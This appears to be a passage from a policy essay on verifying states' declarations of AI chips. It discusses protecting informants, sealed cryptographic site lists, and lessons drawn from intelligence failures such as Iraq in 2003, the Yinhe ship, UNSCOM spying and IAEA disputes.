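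| Sites visited in the year | Chance of a visit without a tip | Operator's estimate that someone informed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 96% |
| 20 | 10% | 53% |
| 50 | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | 50% | 18% |

After twenty visits, the operator would put the odds that there was an informant at only slightly better than even, but that may be enough to start a search for one. Hiding the informant well takes far more visits, and inspectors can still reveal the tip by how they behave, for instance by walking quickly through 19 halls and spending two days in the twentieth. They may also have to wait for a plausible date to visit, and the operator could move the chips on any night before then.

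The method works only at places that inspectors might have visited anyway. It can help find undeclared chips inside a declared data centre, such as a hall of Nvidia chips at a site declared to hold only Huawei ones. If the chips are in an undeclared building, such as a converted warehouse, a visit looks random only if the agreement lets inspectors visit undeclared buildings at random, or gives each party a quota of inspections that it need not justify.

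The inspected state may also suspect that the sites for random visits were not chosen randomly. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, addresses this problem for missile silos by having a public random number generator decide which silos a state would show to be empty. Anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody had influenced the choice. But a public draw would also prevent a body with a tip from secretly adding the site it wants to see.

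### A sealed list of sites

The declaring state has secrets of its own, and may refuse to declare anything if the list could help an enemy choose targets. Glaser and Philippe (2017) note in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* that most states remain reluctant to make baseline declarations of their warheads. Philippe, Glaser and Felten later worked out a solution for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, showing how a state could commit to its complete list on the first day and then reveal it one site at a time.

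The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the text produces a very different string. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice recover the text from the string or find two texts that give the same string.

To commit to a statement, a state hashes it together with a long random number and publishes the result. To open the commitment later, it reveals the statement and the number, and anyone can check them by repeating the calculation. Without the random number, a rival could guess the statement by hashing "5,000 chips", "5,001 chips" and so on until a result matched the published one.

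Suppose a small country divides its map into eight squares and has five sites, in squares 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. It writes an entry for every square, including "nothing here" for squares 3, 5 and 8, and hashes each entry with a separate random number. It then hashes the eight hashes in pairs to get four, those four in pairs to get two, and those two together to get one. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. The country publishes only the root, which doesn't reveal where its sites are or how many it has.

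An inspector now asks about square 4. The country hands over the entry, "5,000 H100-equivalents", with its random number and three other strings: the one for square 3, the joint string for squares 1 and 2, and the joint string for squares 5 to 8. The inspector hashes the entry and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If this produces the published root, the entry was on the original list. The inspector learns nothing about the other seven squares.

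Next, an informant reports 8,000 chips in square 5. When the country opens that entry, it has to reveal "nothing here", because no other text would produce the root. This proves that the chips, if they exist, were not on the original list. Philippe and colleagues would have inspectors visit the place to find out whether the chips are there. If the entry had listed a site, the inspectors could have checked it later, when its turn came.

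The method works for real countries too. Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 squares, each roughly a mile across, for an expected 100 to 200 sites. Opening one square would take 18 extra strings instead of three, and doubling the number of squares adds only one more string. The state can issue a new root at regular intervals and link it to the last, so that nobody can add a site undetected after someone asks about it. Rivals who distrust each other's hash functions can each choose one and combine the two, and the result is secure if either function is.

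Asking the question can still endanger a source. To learn whether square 5 is on the list, the accuser has to name it, and the country then knows that somebody is interested in that square. A square mile of a city contains hundreds of buildings, but the country knows which of them has the chips. The accuser could hide the square that matters by asking about 20, and the same arithmetic would apply as for visits. The country would probably object, because it would have to reveal any real site in the other 19. Cryptographic methods called private information retrieval let someone look up an entry without the owner learning which one, but the scheme does not include them.

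A readable list is safer for the informant than a sealed one. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would both receive the full registers, so an American analyst could look up the hall's address without telling anyone. Sealing the list makes sense mainly when a state would otherwise not declare at all. That seems unlikely for most data centres, which are large and often publicly known. A state might reasonably publish their entries and seal only those for its military sites.

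A sealed list could also let a foreign service check the declared total without asking about any particular place. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data. A state could use the same tools to prove, for example, that its sealed entries add up to 200,000 H100-equivalents. If a foreign service had learned from an informant that the country held 260,000, it would know that 60,000 were missing from the list without having asked a question that could expose the informant.

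## The Iraq failure of 2003 and later accusations

When a declaration does not match a foreign intelligence service's files, the files may be wrong. In December 2002 Iraq declared that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This was essentially true, but American and British intelligence did not believe it, and the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. Governments accused of hiding weapons have brought up the mistake ever since.

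### Weapons that Iraq could not prove it had destroyed

UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave Iraq a last chance to declare its weapons programmes. Under a clause quoted by PBS (2002), false statements or omissions in the declaration would be grounds for finding Iraq in further "material breach" of its obligations.

Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,200 pages on 7 December. Hans Blix, formerly of the IAEA, led the UN inspectors for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and gave the Council his first assessment twelve days later. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002), he said that the weapons chapters contained little that was new. His inspectors could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons. In a few cases, such as anthrax, they had information that seemed to contradict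 Iraq's account, but most questions were open simply because Iraq had not supplied supporting evidence.

Some of that evidence had probably never existed. In 1991 Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret. In a 1997 letter, quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it said it had kept no written or visual records because it had not expected to have to prove the destruction "to anybody". Iraq had also hidden some of the equipment it was supposedly destroying, so the inspectors had good reason not to take its word.

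The inspectors estimated what Iraq had made or bought, subtracted what it had used and what they could confirm as destroyed, and called the rest "unaccounted for". According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation under John Chilcot, some 16,000 empty chemical munitions and 550 filled with mustard gas were unaccounted for, mainly because Iraq had destroyed weapons on its own.

Some of these gaps depended on estimates of what Iraq could have made. For example, in the speech that the White House published as *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), Powell said that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax but that inspectors estimated it could have produced 25,000. The difference of 16,500 litres came from an estimate of Iraq's capacity, and Iraq may never have produced that anthrax.

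Iraq's missing destruction records were weak evidence of hidden weapons, because the records would probably have been missing whether or not Iraq still had the weapons. A government that keeps banned weapons has no destruction records to show, and neither does one that destroyed them secretly to conceal how many it had. If records would be missing 95% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2.

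In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* (9 January 2003), Blix said inspectors could not close a file merely because Iraq was unable to prove a negative. They would have to report that the absence of the item was "not assured". He listed records that could help, including budgets, letters of credit and transport notes, but did not claim that the weapons existed. On 5 February, Powell said they did and estimated Iraq's chemical stockpile at between 100 and 500 tons.

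After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons. Charles Duelfer, the CIA's special adviser to the group, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war (Arms Control Association's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*).

A state could face the same problem with AI chips. In the earlier example, sales records showed 215,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors counted 200,000. If 2% of the chips had failed each year and their owners had thrown them away, that would explain about 12,900 of the missing 15,000 after three years, and resales abroad could explain the other 2,100. But a company that threw away its dead chips, or sold old ones for cash, may have no evidence of this to show an inspector.

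Missing chips may be easier to trace than Iraq's shells because other parties may have kept records. A manufacturer knows which faulty chips came back under warranty, and a foreign customs office may have recorded the resold ones. An agreement could also require owners, from the day it is signed, to report the serial number of every chip they scrap or export, and could let inspectors watch the destruction of large batches. The verification body may have to leave some older losses unexplained, without assuming that the missing chips are in a hidden cluster.

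### One witness who looked like four

Powell also told the Council that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he held up a vial of powder during the speech and said that that amount of a biological weapon could kill thousands. His main source was an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who said he had supervised one of the factories and had been there in 1998 when an accident killed twelve technicians. Powell said that three other sources supported the story.

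The fullest account of what went wrong is *Case Study*, part of the 2005 report by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. Of the four sources on mobile factories, Curveball supplied almost 100 reports and the other three supplied one each. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, issued a notice that one of those three was a fabricator. But it did not recall his report, which then went into both the October 2002 national intelligence estimate and Powell's speech. Another of the three took back his story after the war.

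The Americans could not question Curveball themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed its debriefings to the DIA, which did nothing to vet him. Warnings about him nevertheless reached the CIA for almost three years before the speech.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
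| May 2000 | An American officer who met him noticed that he seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none | The officer told CIA colleagues informally |
| 2001 | Two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took | Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall as a deception |
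| April 2002 | Another foreign service said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it believed much of his account | Analysts still trusted his technical detail |
| Autumn 2002 | A German official told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, by the chief's account | The division raised its doubts, but the weapons analysts won the argument |
| 27 January 2003 | A CIA station abroad reported that nobody had been able to verify his information | Powell used it nine days later |

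In that argument, at a meeting in December 2002, an operations officer said that the supposed confirmation showed only that Curveball had been at a certain site, not that he knew of any weapons work there. A weapons analyst replied that his account was detailed and technically accurate. According to a memo written the next day, American contractors had also replicated his design and "it works". The arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built a replica and that only drawings existed (Aftergood, 2006, *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*). Even a working replica would have shown only that such a factory was possible.

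The division chief told the commission that he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The commission could not establish how the doubts got lost, but it found no evidence that any of the agency's leaders had passed them on to Powell.

After the war, investigators in Iraq learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The Germans finally let the CIA question him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency recalled his reports that May. It suspected he had lied to get permanent asylum.

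### Tubes that fitted a rocket

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres in diameter. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets.

In 1996 Iraq had told international inspectors about a rocket that used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. The US Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, circulated those dimensions in August 2001 and judged that the new tubes were probably for rockets too. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. But the CIA relied on the US Army's experts on conventional weapons, who did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions and wrongly thought the tubes were unsuitable for it. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the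 specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA rejected the idea because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The size of the order also suggested that the tubes were not meant for centrifuges. Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, although 10,000 to 14,000 could have produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. According to the Department of Energy, no country trying to build a bomb had ever run as many centrifuges as the order would have supplied.

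Every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA put great weight on this. It should have asked how much more likely Iraq was to order these tubes if it had a centrifuge programme than if it only wanted rockets. A rocket programme needed tubes of exactly these dimensions, while the Department of Energy thought they were too narrow and their walls too thick for a centrifuge. The order was therefore little or no evidence of a centrifuge programme. Analysts also dismissed the rocket explanation as a "cover story", so even Iraq's denial seemed to support the accusation. The commission observed that this made the theory almost impossible to disprove.

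Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had described Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets to the Security Council on 27 January (UN News (2003)). Powell admitted in his speech that experts disagreed, but he argued that Iraq had specified the tubes far more precisely than American rockets required, and that a smooth protective coating made no sense on something that would soon explode. Independent experts said the coating pointed to rockets, according to a press report republished by the Global Policy Forum.

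Iraq gave the inspectors design documents, purchase records and the minutes of committees that had repeatedly changed the tubes' specifications. From these, ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, as he told the Council on 7 March in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. The Iraq Survey Group later reached the same view, and learned that corrosion had made some rockets misfire, which would explain the coating. It also found that Iraq had accepted less precise tubes from its own factories, and thought that engineers who feared their superiors had probably asked for more precision than they needed. Iraq could answer this accusation because its rocket engineers had kept records, unlike the people who destroyed its chemical weapons.

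### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. American intelligence agencies wrote in their October 2002 estimate that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to buy uranium, though they could not confirm that it had received any. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims about Africa "highly dubious" in a dissent quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

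On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of documents about the supposed sale. The State Department's bureau told other agencies that month that it seriously doubted the documents were genuine. But the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and the agency kept repeating the claim to senior officials without mentioning the doubts. President George W. Bush cited a British version of the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, but Powell left it out of his speech a week later.

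ElBaradei had asked governments in December to share whatever they knew, according to the Iraq Inquiry. He did not get the Niger documents until February. Jacques Baute, who led the nuclear inspections, recalls in the PNNL oral history that he was travelling constantly with ElBaradei at the time. Once he could spend a couple of hours with the documents, "it was obvious that these documents were wrong". He was most troubled that they had already passed through many hands in national intelligence services.

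The documents contained obvious errors. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Others had faulty letterheads, forged signatures and wrong job titles, and the supposed agreement cited an outdated law. The IAEA compared the documents with genuine letters from Niger's government, and on 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic". Four days later, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) did not dispute his finding and added that the United States had expressed concern about the documents when it handed them over.

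The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find a 2001 message in which Iraq's embassy in Nairobi reported turning down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium.

The British version of the claim lasted longer. Lord Butler, who led an official review of British intelligence in 2004, called it "well-founded" because it rested on other reports about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in 1999. The visit took place, but the former head of Iraq's enrichment programme told the Iraq Survey Group that the official had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. The visit alone could not show whether he had gone for that reason or to seek uranium.

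By 7 March the IAEA had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence of a revived weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

### Where the inquiries put the blame

According to the Silberman-Robb commission, American analysts began with a reasonable suspicion that Iraq had weapons, based on its history of using and hiding them. Over time they came to treat this suspicion as fact and required evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. They had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and were afraid of doing so again. The Arms Control Association reported that the commission told Bush the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

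The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. But its mandate did not cover how politicians used the intelligence, and analysts may feel pressure without being ordered to change anything. The Department of Energy, for example, rejected the argument about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, partly because of the Niger claim. One of its analysts admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

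The British inquiries were more critical of how the government presented the intelligence. Butler found that the government had placed more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Chilcot concluded in 2016 that ministers had described Iraq's capabilities with unjustified certainty. This may be the more serious problem for a verification body, which would usually see only the presentation. Powell assured the Security Council that his statements were "not assertions" but facts from "solid intelligence", and its members could not see that nearly everything about the mobile factories came from one man.

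### Did the failure hurt later accusations?

Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, says in the PNNL oral history that the agency had overcome its members' unease about its use of intelligence in the early 1990s, but that the Niger documents put it "back fighting that battle again". She thinks the agency showed it could evaluate such information when it exposed the forgery. Rockwood was well placed to know the mood in Vienna, but she gives no example of a report that the agency could not use or a decision that came out differently as a result.

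The clearest case is a British vote on Syria, held after a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible, and the prime minister, David Cameron, published its conclusions. He admitted to the House of Commons that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion. The House then rejected his motion on military action by 285 votes to 272.

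Cameron had no incentive to exaggerate this problem, so his remark is good evidence that Iraq mattered. The margin was 13, so seven members changing sides would have reversed the result, and even a small effect from Iraq could have been decisive. But the members were voting on whether to support military action, and some who believed that Syria had used the gas still doubted that air strikes would help. Iraq had made members wary of Middle Eastern wars as well as of intelligence, and the vote does not show how much each concern mattered.

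Opinion polls have a similar limit. In a Pew survey a year after the invasion, large majorities in France and Germany said that American and British leaders had lied about Iraq's weapons. Their answers show a loss of trust, but they don't show that people later rejected an accusation they would otherwise have believed. An experiment could test that by reminding half the participants of Iraq before showing all of them the same new accusation. The results would still be weak evidence of how the diplomats who vote on a governing board would react.

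Russia and China have often cited Iraq when rejecting American accusations. Chinese officials have said that Powell's vial contained washing powder, including in response to accusations about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, reminded the Security Council of the vial on 31 January 2022, while dismissing American warnings about Russian troops near Ukraine. Russia invaded less than four weeks later. Its leaders knew what their own army was preparing, so they cannot have rejected the warnings because of Iraq. Russia may have meant the comparison for other governments, but making it does not show that anyone was persuaded.

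Some European governments doubted the warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to be evacuated. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, evidently thought Iraq was part of the reason for the doubts. A week before the invasion, he told the Security Council that he knew some people were recalling earlier intelligence that had not been borne out. But France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, later said French intelligence had doubted the warnings because it thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm. Poland and the Baltic states, which also remembered 2003, took the warnings more seriously because they had long feared Russia.

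The warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine proved right, which should have restored some trust in American and British intelligence. But they are only a partial guide to an accusation about chips. In early 2022 anyone could see the Russian troops in commercial satellite images, and the dispute was about what Russia intended to do with them. An accusation about a hidden cluster would be more like the one about Iraq's mobile factories, because the accuser would first have to convince outsiders that the cluster existed.

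The damage is probably greatest among governments that are neither allies nor rivals of the accuser. If the Iraq failure led such a government to expect an invented report one time in five instead of one time in 20, its estimate of the chance of a hidden cluster in the earlier example would fall from 23% to 13%. A rival that already expected an invented report half the time would have started at 7%, so it had much less trust to lose.

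### Reforms, and what outsiders can see of them

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004 to oversee all American intelligence agencies. Their analysts now have to follow common standards for describing sources and uncertainty. Britain appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis after Butler's review. The DIA began reissuing a fabricator's old reports with a warning attached, so analysts no longer had to remember which ones were false.

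Outsiders can read the standards and check whether a published assessment follows them. In 2007, for example, the American agencies published the main judgements of an estimate on Iran and explained what they meant by words such as "probably". They also concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, which contradicted their earlier view.

Outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether a warning about a source reaches everyone who has used his reports. Even insiders had trouble with this in 2005, when the commission found the American agencies still had no electronic record of which briefings relied on which sources.

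A body that checked chip declarations could ask an accusing government how many original sources it had, whether its own officers had questioned them, and whether any of its experts disagreed. For the mobile factories, honest answers would have been that there was essentially one source, that American intelligence officers had not been allowed to debrief him, and that some CIA officers thought he might be lying. These answers would not have revealed who Curveball was. The government could also promise to tell the body promptly if it withdrew a report. The CIA took fifteen months after Powell's speech to recall Curveball's reports.

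## Why states distrust intelligence supplied by rivals

Explaining where intelligence came from will not satisfy a government that doubts the accuser's motives. It may say that the report is mistaken or invented, that the accuser doesn't report on its own allies, that the inspection is a cover for spying, or that nobody can answer a charge without seeing the evidence. Diplomats often treat these complaints as one, but each needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

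### The ship that carried toys

In late July 1993, American intelligence reported that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking two ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Thiodiglycol is used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride is used to make nerve gas. *Spy vs. Spy* (Van Heijst, 2018) quotes John Tkacik, then a State Department China analyst, who remembers the report as "solid gold intelligence".

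The CIA worried that Chinese officials would get rid of the evidence if they heard about the accusation, so American diplomats first asked the foreign ministry only whether Chinese law allowed the sale of such a chemical abroad. The ministry said the next day that the law did not. The Americans held back the accusation until the ship had left Chinese ports.

China replied that the chemicals were not on board. President Jiang Zemin told American congressmen the same, and China offered to let the cargo be checked in Dubai, according to The Independent. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which by China's account drifted for more than 20 days while the crew ran short of fresh water. It then docked at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, where inspectors opened every container. The first one the Americans went to held toys and ballpoint pens. On 4 September representatives of all three governments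 certified that the chemicals were not there.

The Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of acting as a "self-styled world cop". It also demanded a public apology and compensation, which the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* put at $13 million. The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but said the information came from "a number of credible sources" (Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*). American officials said the government would not apologize because it had acted in good faith, according to a *New York Times* report in Arms Control Wonk's *The Yinhe Incident* (2008).

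Nobody has publicly settled why the intelligence was wrong. Some American officials privately insisted that the chemicals had left China on the ship and that someone had unloaded or dumped them on the way. The shipping line called this "absolutely impossible", according to the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*. Other officials suspected that China had set a trap, because it had made the dispute public itself and said it had proposed a third-party inspection early on. But a government that knew its ship wasn't carrying the chemicals would probably have done the same.

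A better explanation comes from Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford. Citing sources in China, he said the chemicals were on the original loading list but Chinese customs stopped them (Stanford University News Service, 1994). By his account, Beijing had learned of the shipment by intercepting an American agent's report, and assumed the agent would send Washington a correction. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 1997 that the United States had known the goods were "intended to be loaded" and had assumed they had been.

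Hua relied on unnamed sources, and Einhorn kept his full explanation for a closed session. But their accounts agree on the main point, even though Hua was defending China and Einhorn was defending American intelligence. If they are right, the Americans were correct that an order had been placed but wrong that the ship was carrying the goods. An intelligence agency could easily make the same mistake with chips, for example by counting the Californian order for 750 servers, which apparently fell through.

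The affair is a strong reason to treat confident accusations with caution. Several sources seemed to agree, the White House believed them, and the accused side paid for the delay. But it is weak evidence that the United States invents charges, because a government that had made up the cargo would probably not have insisted on opening the containers in front of Saudi and Chinese officials.

China used the mistake immediately. Washington had just imposed sanctions over missile parts that China had allegedly sold to Pakistan, and Chinese officials described both accusations in the same words to suggest that the missile accusation was false too. Tkacik says they kept citing the ship whenever the Americans brought them intelligence. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* suggested that American officials might become hesitant to confront China without conclusive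 evidence.

But an error about one ship was weak evidence about the rest of the trade. In May 1997 the United States sanctioned five Chinese citizens and three companies for knowingly helping Iran's chemical weapons programme, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Sanctions Against Chinese & Hong Kong Individuals and Firms* (1997). A sceptic in Beijing could object that the claim of knowing help was also only an American finding.

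An accuser can reduce such errors by saying whether its evidence shows that chips were ordered, shipped or installed, and when it last checked. Penalties could discourage deliberate abuse. During talks on a nuclear test ban in 1996, Austria proposed that a state that abused its right to request inspections should pay the costs and temporarily lose both that right and its seat on the governing council (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Third Plenary Meeting*, 1996). But such a penalty would not have helped the owners of the Yinhe if the Americans honestly believed their sources.

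### True reports about enemies only

An accuser can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose China and an American ally each hide four clusters, and American intelligence finds two in each country. If Washington reports only the two in China, both reports are true, but the verification body will think China cheats and the ally does not.

Carnegie and Carson argue that well-informed states gain influence over which countries an international body examines. According to the review of their book in Ethics & International Affairs, the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does. As a result, the agency has looked harder at countries outside the American alliance system, such as Iran, than at American allies, such as Pakistan.

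The comparison with Pakistan is weaker than it looks because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency can therefore inspect only particular facilities there and has no general mandate to search for undeclared ones, even if someone reports them.

South Korea is a closer comparison, because it had joined the treaty. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77%. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report the case to the Security Council, and Iranian officials have complained of a double standard. But the board may also have been lenient because the experiments had produced only about 0.2 grams and South Korea had disclosed them itself.

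Maslov and Ustinov, two Russian diplomats in Vienna writing in a personal capacity, say in *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020) that information from third parties was the basis for almost all the IAEA board's findings of non-compliance. They list Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. This overstates the role of intelligence, since Romania's new government had called in the inspectors itself and the agency's own samples were central to the North Korean case. But none of the six countries was an American ally at the time.

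A state that has hidden chips is still at fault even if its neighbour has hidden some too. Any member may submit information, but few have the satellites or informants to do so. Austria recognised this in the test-ban talks. It supported a French compromise under which, if the treaty's own sensors had also detected the suspicious event, an inspection would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. A request based only on a state's national technical means would need the council's approval.

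A chip verification body could correct part of the bias by doing some of the searching itself. If it bought satellite images of every member's territory on the same schedule, it would find some large clusters that no government wanted to report. It would still depend on governments for information about small ones.

### Eavesdropping through the inspectors in Iraq

Iraq accused UN inspectors of spying throughout the 1990s, and it was partly right. The Security Council had created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments that kept paying them, and the United States flew U-2 spy planes for it. Iraq kept moving documents and equipment to keep them from inspectors, so in the mid-1990s UNSCOM began listening to the radio traffic of the units it suspected of hiding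 them.

Those units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so a recording that could lead inspectors to a truck full of files could also help a foreign government find him. After newspapers reported the eavesdropping in January 1999, American officials acknowledged that the United States had helped with it, but said the purpose was to support the inspections, not to undermine the Iraqi government.

In March the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden equipment in the commission's remote camera system and had allegedly used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling the commission. Rolf Ekéus, who led the commission until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had sought information outside the commission's mandate, including Saddam's whereabouts.

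The eavesdropping the commission knew about is well established, but the story of the hidden equipment depends on unnamed sources. Some of those sources were American officials, who had little reason to invent something so embarrassing to their own side. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed the headquarters and barracks of some of the same security units. Outsiders can't tell how much of the target list came from the inspections. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years after the bombing and cited the spying as a reason.

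A year after the bombing, the Security Council replaced the commission with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees on UN salaries. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would get no inspection data in return.

Withholding inspectors' findings from the intelligence service that supplied a tip is a good answer to the problem, but the service may then go on trusting a bad informant. A body that inspects chips could tell the service only whether the chips were there, and keep details of the building's layout, guards and network to itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes the opposite approach and would even give Washington and Beijing the full list of chips in India or France.

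### Iran's charge that the IAEA leaked

In June 2025, just before Israel attacked Iran, Iranian state media said that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists and that some of them had later been killed. They said the proof was in documents that Iranian intelligence had obtained from Israel. Iran also said that the agency's 31 May report had prepared the way for the attack. In July, it suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

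Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, denied that the report had provided grounds for war. He told CNN that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official, also rejects the connection in an interview with Gevorgyan (*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, 2026). He notes that the agency issued reports close to the attacks of both 2025 and 2026, so observers could easily assume that the reports had led to the attacks.

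Iran's evidence about the scientists has the same faults that Iran finds in the case against itself. It consists of documents taken from an enemy and released by a government with an obvious motive, and outsiders have had no good way to test them. Israel could also have found names elsewhere. A 2007 Security Council sanctions resolution publicly listed several Iranians, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom assassins killed in 2020, and Fereydoon Abbasi, who died in the Israeli attack of June 2025. The public evidence neither shows nor rules out that the agency leaked names.

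Iran has better grounds for a broader complaint about confidentiality. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, reports that officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press an alleged Iranian document with calculations about a nuclear explosion. Hibbs concluded from his own conversations that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had probably already evaluated it. The IAEA was not shown to be the source of the leak, but readers could easily take the document for part of its case.

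The International Atomic Energy Agency sends its reports on Iran to its member states, which include the United States and Israel. Iran's enemies can therefore learn how much enriched uranium it has without a leak. A chip register sent to every party would have the same problem, and removing the addresses from the circulated version would be a simple precaution.

### Russia's objection to "intelligence-driven" inspections

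The complaint that a state cannot answer secret evidence goes back at least to December 1991, when Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked its board to let the agency use intelligence from its members. He proposed that two specialists reporting directly to him receive and assess the intelligence. He conceded that governments might have ulterior motives for supplying it, but thought ignoring it would be a bigger mistake than relying on it too much.

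Western governments agreed, but many developing countries, speaking through the Group of 77, objected that the agency would come to resemble Interpol and depend on reports from national intelligence services. According to Maslov and Ustinov, the board confirmed in February 1992 that the agency could seek additional information, but it did not take up Blix's call for all members to share what they knew.

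The argument revived around 2012, when Russian diplomats began to call the agency's approach "intelligence-driven" instead of "information-driven", the agency's own term. Hibbs explains that Moscow feared bad information could give the United States a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had allies and interests. Moscow was also unhappy with how the agency had handled the information about a former Soviet weapons scientist in Iran.

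Russia wanted the agency to consider third-party information only if its staff were ready to defend it in an open discussion with member states. Western governments dismissed such proposals as "micromanagement", according to Maslov and Ustinov.

A serious argument supports the Russian position. Rauf says governments often give the agency intelligence on condition that it does not show the accused state the material or name the supplier. That state then has to answer a question without knowing what prompted it. Hibbs adds that a government may degrade a photograph before handing it over, so even the agency's own experts have trouble telling whether it is genuine.

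But defending the evidence openly would also inform the state that is hiding something, so a strict version of the rule would exclude many reports that only a well-placed person could supply.

A vote in June 2020 also suggests that disclosing the source of intelligence might not be enough to win Russia's support. The agency wanted access to two undeclared sites in Iran, and it was public knowledge that Israel had given it documents from the stolen nuclear archive. Iran called the documents fabricated and said they created no obligation to respond. Russia and China voted against the resolution asking for access, though they may have had other objections, for instance that the public did not know which document pointed to which site. The resolution passed, and inspectors later found uranium particles at both sites, so the inspection that the two governments opposed turned out to be justified.

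A narrower version of Russia's rule would be easier to defend. The body could treat secret intelligence only as a lead and base any finding of a violation on evidence it could show the accused state. Rauf similarly says that intelligence may justify a question but that the agency needs additional evidence to go further. For chips, such evidence could be a serial number that inspectors read themselves or a refusal to let them in. If the chips were gone before the inspectors arrived, the body might have no evidence it could show, and it would then be unable to uphold a true accusation.

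### When each side is accuser, accused and judge

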